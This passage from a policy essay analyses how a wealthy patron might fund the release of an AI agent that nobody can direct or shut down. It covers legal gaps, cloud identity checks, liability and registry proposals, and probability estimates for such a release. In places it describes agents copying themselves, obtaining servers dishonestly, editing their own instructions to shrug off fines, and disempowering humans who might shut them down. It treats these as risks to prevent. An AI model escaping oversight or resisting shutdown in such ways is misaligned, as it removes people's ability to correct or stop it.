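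Doubt about whether the project is illegal also helps the patron keep staff quiet. A patron whose project breaks no obvious law might well sue an engineer for talking about it, whereas Simon Mann couldn't have sued a mercenary for talking about a coup. Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report a suspected violation of the law. California's frontier-AI law of 2025 (SB 53) also protects some who report a catastrophic danger, but only if they work for a developer of the largest models.

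American banks have a wider duty to report. They must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect a crime, or if it is out of character for the customer and they can find no reasonable explanation. They may not tell the customer. Salaries and server bills would look like those of any start-up, so the payment most likely to stand out is the endowment, perhaps $5.5 million sent to a cryptocurrency wallet that no company controls. Even that might be unremarkable for a customer worth a billion dollars. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so a report on the patron could easily sit unread until after the release.

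Lawyers may understand the purpose better than the engineers do, because they would draft the documents that leave no human in charge of the money. In most American states a lawyer is allowed, but not required, to break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. An agent that might hurt someone in a few years probably wouldn't meet that test. A lawyer who dislikes the plan is more likely to turn down the work than to report it, and the patron can then try another firm.

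Relatives often know what someone is planning, though they rarely have a legal duty to report it. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks largely by themselves. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends about their intentions. The sample leaves out people who never came to light, and they may have been more discreet. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", told nobody and posted or planted bombs for 17 years, until his brother recognised his ideas in a manifesto published in newspapers. A patron's relatives also have a financial motive to intervene, because the endowment reduces their inheritance. They can ask a court to take over the patron's affairs, but they would have to prove incapacity, and strange beliefs about AI don't amount to that.

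Any of these people can prevent a release only by speaking up before it happens, because the patron cannot recall the agent afterwards. They can still help to convict the patron after the release.

### Identity checks on rented compute

The company that rents out the servers still hosts the agent after the patron has gone. It can see who pays, how heavily the servers are used and roughly where the traffic goes. But it can't easily tell what a model is doing, and American law gives it no general duty to find out.

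In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The proposal would not have covered an American patron. The department had not adopted it when the administration changed a year later, and in late 2026 the United States still appears to have no general rule requiring identity checks for renting AI chips.

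A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting compute in third countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule will bring much closer scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad.

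Overseas data centres will presumably now have to ask corporate customers where they and their parent companies are based. A patron with a company in Zurich or Delaware could answer truthfully and still rent eight chips.

Even a thorough identity check doesn't tell the supplier what a customer intends to do, and a patron with a respectable company has little reason to hide their name. The check would hinder the agent more, because it would need an identity of its own, or a person willing to lend one, each time it tried to rent a server for a new copy. Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that an agent could pay somebody to open the account. That is plausible, but it would slow the agent down and create a witness.

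Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power. This would work best against an agent that copies itself quickly, because an endowed agent that runs on one server for years buys nothing unusual.

### Terrorism law

Laws against funding terrorism seem to be the obvious way to prosecute a patron. Sections 2339A and 2339B of the US federal criminal code punish "material support", which includes money, equipment, training and expert advice. A 1999 United Nations convention requires its member states to make terrorist financing a crime. The table compares these laws with the more ordinary ones that might apply.

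| Law | What the prosecutor or victim must prove | Difficulty with an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | The patron gave support knowing or intending that it would be used for a listed crime | The patron may intend no listed crime |
| Section 2339B | The patron knowingly supported a designated foreign terrorist organisation | The agent is not an organisation, and nobody has designated it |
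| 1999 UN convention | The patron provided funds, intending or knowing that they would pay for a listed treaty offence, or for killing or seriously injuring civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government | The listed treaties don't cover computer crime, and the patron may want no deaths |
| US computer crime law | The patron intended unauthorised access or damage | An agent that pays its way may break into nothing at first |
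| Negligence | The patron's carelessness caused the victim's loss | The victim must trace the loss to the patron |

Section 2339B is the easiest of the terrorism laws to use against an ordinary donor. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that the donor knew about the group's designation or its terrorist activity, but not that the donor wanted to further terrorism. However, the Secretary of State can designate only foreign organisations, and software running on rented servers isn't one.

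Section 2339A doesn't require that the support go to a designated group, and its long list of crimes includes some serious computer attacks, among them deliberately damaging ten or more computers within a year by sending them harmful code. A patron who knew that an agent would spread in this way could therefore be guilty, though one who merely suspected it probably would not be. A patron who sincerely believed that software can't hurt anyone would have a good defence. The statute was also plainly written for cases where a human criminal uses the support, and software can't commit a crime. Prosecutors could reply that the patron committed the crime personally, using the agent as a tool, but no court appears to have decided the point.

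Under the convention, someone who funds an agent to kill officials until a government gives in commits the offence even if the agent never spends the money. The drafters evidently had hostage-takers and bombers in mind, and the convention is a poor fit for a patron who wants everyone dead, because that person isn't trying to frighten a population or change a government's policy. A judge might still infer such a purpose from the nature of the act, and the law of murder would apply in any case.

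### Computer crime and negligence

The closest legal precedent for a release is from 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines. A jury convicted him in 1990, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. An appeals court later held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

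Congress has since revised the statute, but the case still suggests that people who release a program designed to break into computers can't defend themselves by saying they only wanted to see what would happen. The case is less useful against a patron whose agent rents its servers and pays its bills. If that agent starts hacking a year later, prosecutors would have to show that the patron intended the hacking.

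The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warned companies in July that they could face criminal and civil liability under existing law if their agents began hacking on their own initiative. The advice was meant for businesses that want to keep their agents under control. A patron who had paid to have the controls removed would be in a worse position before a jury.

Negligence doesn't require intent to cause harm, so it probably covers more releases than the criminal laws do. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*, California's AB 316 bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law also covers people who modify an AI system, as a patron's engineers would. But the victim must still prove that the patron's carelessness caused the loss, which could be very difficult if the agent has rewritten its own code and copied itself several times since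 the patron last worked on it. Hu and Rong call this "diffused accountability".

Two recent articles find current law inadequate, but they focus mainly on AI companies. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make those companies accountable for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the most important gaps concern the liability of model developers. A private patron who adapts a published model fits neither approach well, because the company that trained the model may never have heard of that person.

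### Frontier-AI laws and bills

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to whoever trains a very large model. California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 69 million chip-hours. Running 1,000 chips for a month, as in the adaptation costed earlier, uses 720,000 chip-hours, or about one per cent of that.

The European Union's rules lead to the same result. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even for a model that took as little compute to train as DeepSeek's V3, the patron's 720,000 chip-hours would be about a quarter of that compute.

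Three American proposals from 2026 would go further, though none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This might not cover a patron who adapts an existing model and runs it on a rented server without offering it to anyone else, because that isn't a release in the usual sense. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards that a patron could break.

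The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to filling the gap in negligence law. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but its usefulness depends on who counts as the developer. If the patron does, the bill would fill much of the gap. If the company that trained the original model does, victims would be suing a firm, perhaps in China, that gave its model away and had no part in releasing the agent.

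Other bills target companies even more clearly. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. Companies can't do that to copies that other people have downloaded. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

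The LessWrong essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that systems built on open models outside the big laboratories are at least as dangerous as those inside, and much harder to manage. Judging by these laws and bills, legislators have concentrated on the laboratories, which is understandable because laboratories are easier for regulators to find.

### A defendant with much to lose

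In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed why the threat of a lawsuit often fails to make people careful. A court can't take more than the defendant has. So someone with $10,000 who might cause $10 million of damage has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $10,000.

Roughly, the expected cost of liability is

p × q × min(h, y),

where p is the chance that the agent causes harm, q is the chance that a court holds the patron responsible, h is the size of the harm and y is what the patron can lose. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and a court would trace half of such cases to the person responsible. An engineer with savings of $200,000 faces an expected cost of $10,000. A patron with $1 billion faces $50 million, which is 5,000 times as much and half of the $100 million that unlimited liability would come to.

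A billionaire is therefore close to the ideal target for liability, unlike the defendants Shavell worried about, who can't pay for the harm they cause. But this depends on the patron expecting to be alive, identifiable and within reach of the courts. A dying patron can still worry about the heirs, because victims can usually sue an estate. However, estates are normally wound up within a few years, and an agent built to run for decades might do its damage after the heirs have spent the money. A patron who hides well is less likely to be held liable. One who lives abroad may lose only the assets in the victim's country, as Konstantin Malofeev lost his American bank investment.

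Liability also fails to deter a patron who is certain that nothing will go wrong. Some of the people Dean Ball met believe that computation can never be unsafe. For them the probability of harm, p, is zero, so their expected loss from liability is also zero, however large their fortune.

### Holding the releaser liable

CNAS, as quoted by Hermes, recommended that Congress "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow". Qu and colleagues doubt that such rules would deter everyone. They argue that liability depends on an identifiable owner who stays accountable, and that people with ideological or malicious motives may not care about legal risk, especially when a release costs little.

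Their objection is stronger against a lone engineer than against a billionaire, who has more to lose and leaves more records. The proposal might also deter the people whose help many patrons would need to complete a release. If people who knowingly helped were also liable, the one or two engineers who understood the plan would be risking their homes for somebody else's cause. Lawyers would have a reason to refuse the work, and insurers would have a reason to ask questions.

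The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on harm, so it would not deter a patron who expects none. Making it a crime to knowingly release an agent that nobody can shut down would deter such people better, because they could be punished even if the agent hurt no one. The crime would also be easier to prove than an intention to cause harm, and staff and banks would have a definite offence to report. An artist who wants credit for the release would be especially easy to catch.

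Such an offence would be hard to draft. A definition broad enough to cover every patron might also cover a company that publishes a model's weights, or someone who forgets to turn off a trading program. Requiring proof that the person knew nobody could stop the agent would protect most of these people and companies. The offence would still punish some harmless experiments, but that seems acceptable if the alternative is waiting to see which experiments cause harm.

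CNAS also wants a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which companies and researchers formed in 2009 to fight a worm that had infected millions of computers. The group kept the worm's makers from using it by blocking the internet addresses through which they could have sent it orders, but the worm stayed on huge numbers of machines for years. This makes the group a weak precedent for dealing with autonomous agents, because cutting a program off from its owner achieves nothing if the owner has already given up control of it.

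### Regulating the agents themselves

Other proposals would apply to the agent after its release. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball warns that a complete ban would push self-sovereign agents into crime. He points to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. Pearson discusses a related paper, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which argues that an agent with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would do best by disempowering the humans who might shut it down.

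This argument applies only partly to an endowed agent, which doesn't need to steal to support itself but still needs someone to sell it compute. If suppliers obeyed a ban, the agent would either run out of time on its existing servers or have to get new ones dishonestly. Ball's objection also doesn't apply to a ban on people releasing agents. Governments could punish the patron and still let an existing agent trade lawfully, although a patron who expected the agent to keep that freedom might find releasing it more attractive.

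Ball prefers permanent identifiers for agents. One version would tie each agent to its model family, so that crimes by some copies could get every self-sovereign copy of that model blacklisted. He hopes this would encourage the AI systems that do research at AI companies to align their successors well. But blacklisting a patron's agent this way might also block thousands of well-behaved agents running on the same open-weight model, and the patron's engineers could alter the model until it was hard to recognise. Nobody has built the system Ball describes, and he expects the US government to fail if it takes the lead.

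The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) proposes a federal register that advanced agents would have to enter before release. Law-abiding developers would presumably comply, but a patron who wants to escape control would have reason not to. Pearson sees the same problem with asking agents to identify themselves, and adopts the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison with maritime law. A ship that belongs to no country is presumed unlawful, and every compliant company could similarly refuse to serve an unregistered agent. Pearson concedes that privately owned hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative suppliers would leave gaps, so that the system would mostly catch agents already inclined to obey the law.

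Pearson's essay also considers, without endorsing it, a requirement that such agents hold capital that a court could seize. The idea comes from banking, where owners take fewer risks when more of their own money is at stake. For this to work, an agent must have a lasting identity, value money, and keep its money where courts can reach it. A lasting identity is the hardest condition to meet. An agent is a program that calls a model, and either part can be copied or swapped, so the agent that pays the fine may not be the one that made the decision. An agent could also edit its own instructions so that fines no longer affected its decisions, or accept fines as a cost of pursuing its goals.

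Pearson notes a paradox in the scheme, since an agent needs money to register and so must first earn some outside the system. A patron removes that problem by supplying the deposit. A fine would also matter to an endowed agent, because losing $1 million would cost it more than four years' rent on a $25-an-hour server. But an agent with $5.5 million can't pay for $2 billion of damage, so Shavell's problem returns, with the agent as the defendant too poor to pay. Insurance could cover the difference if any insurer knew how to price the risk. Without insurance, victims would still need to find the patron to recover the rest.

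## How likely a privately funded release is

Nobody has counted the rich people who would pay for an ownerless agent, and there may not be any. The chance of a release can still be roughly estimated by guessing what share of people meet each condition and multiplying the guesses. The estimate is no better than the guesses, but it shows which of them matter most.

### The calculation

The expected number of releases is

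λ = N × b × a × o × h,

where

- N is the number of people rich enough to pay,
- b is the share of them whose beliefs fit a release,
- a is the share of those believers who would act by spending serious money on one,
- o is the share of those spenders who would prefer the agent to have no owner, and
- h is the share of those who obtain competent help, including help with keeping the agent running.

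The estimate covers 2027 through 2031. A release counts if the agent runs for at least a month while nobody can direct it or shut it down, even if it does no harm.

If patrons act independently, the chance of at least one release is 1 − e^(−λ). This is almost the same as λ when λ is small, 63% when λ is 1, and 95% when λ is 3.

Suppose there are 3,000 billionaires and, using round numbers for illustration, that 1 in 100 has a fitting belief (b). That gives 30 people. If 1 in 30 of them would spend money on it (a), one person remains. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance that this person wants the agent to have no owner (o), and a 1 in 3 chance that they find competent help (h). The expected number of releases is then 0.033, and the chance of at least one is about 3%.

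With the same shares, the 500,000 or so people worth over $30 million would include 5,000 believers. About 167 of those would spend money, and 17 of that group would want the agent to have no owner. The expected number who succeed is 5.6, so the chance of at least one release is 99.6%.

### How many people could pay

The figure of 3,000 is close to the 3,028 billionaires on Forbes's 2025 list, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 2026 list has 3,428, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*. Fortune (2026) reported that Altrata, a company that sells data on wealthy people, counts about 4,000.

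Further down the scale, Altrata's *World Ultra Wealth Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of people worth more than $100 million at over 117,000, almost double the 2015 figure, and the number worth more than $30 million at 556,850. The property consultancy Knight Frank counts 713,626 people in roughly the same group, according to Dayanand's *World adds 89 ultra-rich people a day despite market uncertainty*. The gap between these two counts changes the expected number of releases by less than a third.

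| Group | People | Expected releases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires, round figure | 3,000 | 0.033 | 3% |
| Billionaires, Forbes 2026 | 3,428 | 0.038 | 4% |
| Worth over $100 million | 117,000 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Worth over $30 million, round figure | 500,000 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| Worth over $30 million, Altrata | 556,850 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

The last two rows are probably far too high, because they are based on the assumption that someone with $30 million is as ready to pay as a billionaire. The ten-engineer project costed earlier, plus a permanent endowment for one server, comes to about $12.5 million. That is 1.25% of a billion-dollar fortune but more than 40% of a $30 million one, and much of a fortune that size may be tied up in a house or a business. Along with its count of people worth over $30 million, Altrata estimated that they had $26 trillion in investable assets,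 and its *Who are the ultra wealthy in 2026* gives their total wealth as $63.8 trillion. If the same proportion applied to someone worth exactly $30 million, they would have about $12 million to invest, and the project would take all of it.

Some people give all their money to a cause, but fewer than give one per cent of it. If one in 1,000 believers in the larger group would pay, instead of one in 30, the expected number falls from 5.6 to 0.17 and the chance of a release falls to 15%.

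### Which guess matters most

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some inputs matter more than others only because a reasonable guess at them could be further off. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values used for 3,000 billionaires.

| Input | Illustrative value | Low to high | Chance of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
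| People rich enough | 3,000 | 3,000 to 500,000 | 3% to 99.6% |
| Share with a fitting belief | 1/100 | 1/1,000 to 1/10 | 0.3% to 28% |
| Share who would act | 1/30 | 1/1,000 to 1/10 | 0.1% to 10% |
| Share who prefer no owner | 1/10 | 1/100 to 1/2 | 0.3% to 15% |
| Share who obtain competent help | 1/3 | 1/10 to 2/3 | 1% to 6% |

The estimate depends most on the number of people, although that is the only input anyone has measured. The uncertainty is over which count to use, which depends on what a release costs and how much of a fortune a believer would give up. Among the four shares, belief and willingness to act have the widest ranges. If all four shares are at the low end, the chance that any of 3,000 billionaires releases an agent is about one in 330,000, whereas if all four are at the high end, the estimate is that ten of them do.

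With ranges this wide, the central figure of 3% is misleadingly low. Suppose the illustrative shares are a middle guess that could be ten times too high or too low, so that the true expected number for billionaires is equally likely to be 0.0033, 0.033 or 0.33. The chances of a release are then 0.3%, 3% and 28%, which average 11%. The same averaging lowers the figure for the larger group from 99.6% to 81%, because raising an expected number that is already above five hardly changes the chance, while cutting it to 0.56 more than halves the chance.

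### What can inform the shares

The historical record is most useful for estimating how many patrons would prefer no owner. Of the twelve historical patrons, only the French bitcoin donor clearly chose to give up all control from the start. That is close to the illustrative one in ten, but it is weak evidence for that figure. Even if the twelve were a random sample of patrons, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. They are not a random sample, because they include only people who came to light. The record can't be used to estimate the share of believers who act, because historians know who paid John Brown but not how many rich abolitionists considered doing so and decided against it.

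Surveys seem a more promising way to measure belief. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a LessWrong essay, combines polls from many countries and estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6% to 12% of the world, are ideological fanatics. The estimate is based mainly on support for ideological violence and, according to the essay, depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic.

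Polls of this kind can greatly overstate support for fringe views. According to the Polarization Research Lab, a study of American support for political violence found that the median estimate fell from 18.5% to 2.9% when researchers asked better questions and accounted for whether respondents were engaged. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, explain that inattentive respondents inflate estimates of fringe views. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?* describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had meant by their answers, and most of those who had said "yes" had misread the question. The researcher behind it wrote in TribLive that almost 15% had said violence could sometimes be justified, but many were thinking of events such as the American Revolution,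 and only about 3% had the present-day United States in mind.

These surveys also measure the wrong beliefs for predicting a release. A study of 18,128 people in 58 countries found two basic motives for supporting violence against other groups: protecting one's own group and establishing its dominance (University of Copenhagen, 2026). A nationalist with either motive would want to keep control of an AI agent. Someone who believes that owning an AI is wrong, or that software can't be unsafe, might be horrified by violence and would then count as a moderate in all of these polls.

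Stated intentions are more relevant evidence. Dean Ball reports that some well-resourced people plan to release agents. This suggests that some rich people do hold beliefs that favor a release and prefer that the agents have no owner, but his report gives no number for estimating what share of rich people do.

### Why the smallest shares can't be measured

Suppose one person in 1,000 holds some belief, and 4% of survey respondents answer yes-or-no questions at random. Half of that 4% will say "yes" by chance, so about 2.1% of respondents will appear to hold the belief. That is 21 times the true figure, and a larger sample won't correct it.

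The past behaviour of billionaires isn't much more informative. Forbes's annual counts for the past 20 years add up to roughly 40,000 billionaire-years. By a standard statistical rule, an event that hasn't happened in n person-years could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. So even on the generous assumption that no billionaire paid for a private act of mass violence in those 20 years, the true rate could be as high as one in 13,000 per year. At that rate, 3,400 billionaires would produce about 1.3 events over five years, with a better than 70% chance of at least one. A record with no such acts therefore couldn't rule out a substantial chance of a release.

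Ownerless agents have a much shorter record. Open-weight models good enough to make such an agent plausible have existed for perhaps a year, so the absence of any known release is only weak evidence that the shares are small.

### Shares that depend on one another

Multiplying the shares is exact if each share describes only the people who met the earlier conditions. Estimating each share from rich people in general and then multiplying is a mistake, because it treats the conditions as unrelated.

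A patron who objects to owning an AI will almost by definition prefer an agent without an owner. If every believer who would spend money felt this way, o would be 1 instead of 1/10, and the chance for 3,000 billionaires would rise from 3% to 28%. Other links could lower the chance. Someone sure enough of a strange belief to spend millions on it may be a poor judge of engineers, and may ignore those who disagree, as Shoko Asahara did. If only one such patron in 30 got competent help, the chance would fall to 0.3%.

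Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes a dangerous person's motive from their aim. It lists four aims, from killing much of the population to causing human extinction, and treats them as largely independent of motive. Two patrons who despise humanity might therefore have different aims, and perhaps only one of them would have a use for an agent that nobody controls.

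The patrons' chances of success are also linked. Setting h to 1/3 could mean that one patron in three finds good enough help, or that there is a one in three chance that current models can survive without an owner. For billionaires, the chance of at least one release is about 3% either way. For the 500,000, it is 99.6% under the first reading but 33% under the second, because about 17 patrons succeed if the models are good enough and none do if they aren't. Adding more patrons would not raise the 33%, since they would all fail for the same reason.

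### From many people to near-certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument from large numbers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that cities would soon be destroyed, because among billions of people there are always some who would do it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. He calls people who would help to destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks there are plausibly more than one in a million of them.

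If one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, the world's eight billion people include about 8,000 of them, so there is a strong case that someone would use a weapon that everyone had. The case is much weaker for the rich. At the same rate, there is a 43% chance that the 556,850 people worth over $30 million include at least one such person, and a 0.3% chance that the 3,428 billionaires do. But a patron could release an agent without wanting to destroy anything, for example as an art project or because they think AI is harmless.

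Airline pilots offer a rough check on Bostrom's figure, because each of them can kill hundreds of people. Investigators or outside experts attribute about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1990 to deliberate acts by pilots. With perhaps 200,000 airline pilots working in an average year, that is roughly one per million pilot-years. At the same rate, 3,400 billionaires would produce 0.017 such acts in five years. The rate for billionaires could be higher, because nobody screens them as airlines screen pilots, or lower, because a release takes months of work rather than the minutes a crash takes, which gives a patron time to reconsider.

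The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable by giving more people this kind of power. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very few groups usually have the power to influence events such as nuclear war. If the same is true of ownerless agents, estimating the risk by counting people exaggerates it, because most of those counted could never carry out a release.

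A second argument from numbers applies even if nobody wants to cause harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom could take a step that affects everybody. Each person estimates how good the step would be, with random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the error, p is 16%, and with only four people the chance is about 50%.

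Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, once released something that could multiply. In 1859 he had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm. They and their descendants stripped huge areas of farmland. In a 2022 genetic study, Joel Alves and colleagues traced the invasion mainly to Austin's shipment. Settlers had been importing rabbits since 1788, but most of those earlier introductions came to nothing, as many releases of AI agents probably would.

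The curse applies to patrons who sincerely think an ownerless agent would be good for the world. But its prediction for a large group depends on how often people make very large errors, and nobody can measure a share that small. Suppose a release is so clearly a bad idea that it would look good only to someone whose error is at least four standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, about one person in 32,000 makes that mistake. There is then a 9% chance that at least one of 3,000 billionaires makes it, and it is almost certain that at least one of 500,000 rich people does. If it takes an error of five standard deviations, those chances fall to 0.1% and 13%.

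The model also assumes that people err independently and that acting costs nothing. Rich people interested in AI read many of the same essays, and some socialize with each other, so they may all be right or all be wrong. A patron must spend millions of dollars, which presumably deters anyone who thinks a release would be only slightly beneficial.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to defer to the group, because mavericks have often brought progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone has usually turned out well. That is a reason not to discourage mavericks in general, but it doesn't change how likely one of them is to release an agent.

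The size of the group also affects what prevention can achieve. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%, because enough people would usually remain to cause a disaster. The astronomer Milan Ćirković nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. His proposal looks better when there are few potential actors. If the expected number of releases is 0.033, halving any of the shares halves the chance of a release. If it is 5.6, halving a share reduces the chance from 99.6% to 94%.

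### What wealth adds to skill

A skilled engineer who holds the belief might not need a patron. Suppose a million people have the skill to adapt an open-weight model and the money to run it for a month or two. If the same shares of them held the belief, acted on it and preferred an agent with no owner, they would release 33 agents in five years, or between six and seven a year. That is about a thousand times the number expected from billionaires. If no lone engineer releases an agent in 2027 or 2028, then either the shares are much too high or the models aren't yet good enough, and the estimate for rich patrons should come down as well.

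Wealth still makes a release more likely, most obviously by allowing two people to do what neither could do alone. Without a patron, one person must have the belief, the skill, the savings and a year with no other job. With a patron, the engineer needs only the belief and the skill, and the patron needs only the belief and the money. Far more pairs than individuals could meet these requirements, but the two still have to find each other, and an engineer who advertises for a backer may come to the attention of the police before finding one.

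Money also pays for scale. An engineer with $200,000 can rent one server for most of a year, while a wealthy patron can start ten copies of an agent in different places and keep the rest running long after the first few are lost. The extra copies help most when the agent has to survive takedowns.

A third advantage is that a patron can pay for more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, an engineer who can pay for two succeeds 19% of the time, and a patron who can pay for twenty succeeds 88% of the time. This assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons and that somebody can tell why each one failed, as Aum's chemists could but its biologists couldn't. If the attempts fail because the models aren't good enough, a patron can still keep paying the engineer until better ones appear, while an engineer living on savings can't wait long.

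### If the cost keeps falling

Falling costs could make rich patrons matter less. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) says that deliberately harmful agents used to be limited to wealthy people and groups because training advanced models was expensive, but that published models have removed most of that barrier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) predicts that even actors with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. If a release cost $10,000, a billionaire would have little advantage over a software engineer, and there are far more software engineers than billionaires.

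The same fall in price would let many more people fund a release. The consulting firm Capgemini counts 25.3 million people with at least $1 million to invest, according to Bloominglobal's *Global Millionaire Count Hits Record 25.3 Million In 2025* (2026). If the illustrative shares applied to all of them, we would expect 281 releases in five years. That number is hard to believe, which suggests that the shares are too high for ordinary millionaires, or too high for everyone. But even if they were 100 times too high, the expected number would be 2.8, which gives a 94% chance of at least one release. The number of rich people is also growing. Altrata expects 734,100 people to be worth over $30 million by 2030, according to AAP's *Global wealth detaches from borders* (2026).

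Both arguments can be right, because a falling price makes it more likely that somebody releases an agent but barely changes the chance that a billionaire does. The very rich therefore matter most while a release is possible but still expensive. Bostrom makes a similar point about a weapon that a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. He thinks such a weapon would greatly increase the danger from well-resourced groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, though it might not threaten civilisation. Adapting an open-weight model also takes a team of about five.

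How long this period lasts depends on how fast the price falls. If the $12.5 million project became ten times cheaper every year, it would cost $12,500 in three years, and almost any engineer could afford it. If it became three times cheaper every year, reaching that price would take about six years. The cost of skill could well fall that quickly, since AI models now do much of the engineering. Upkeep may not get cheaper as fast, because rents for AI chips have been rising. Its cost will fall only if smaller models become good enough to run an agent. Until then, a patron's main advantage over a lone engineer will be being able to pay the rent for longer.
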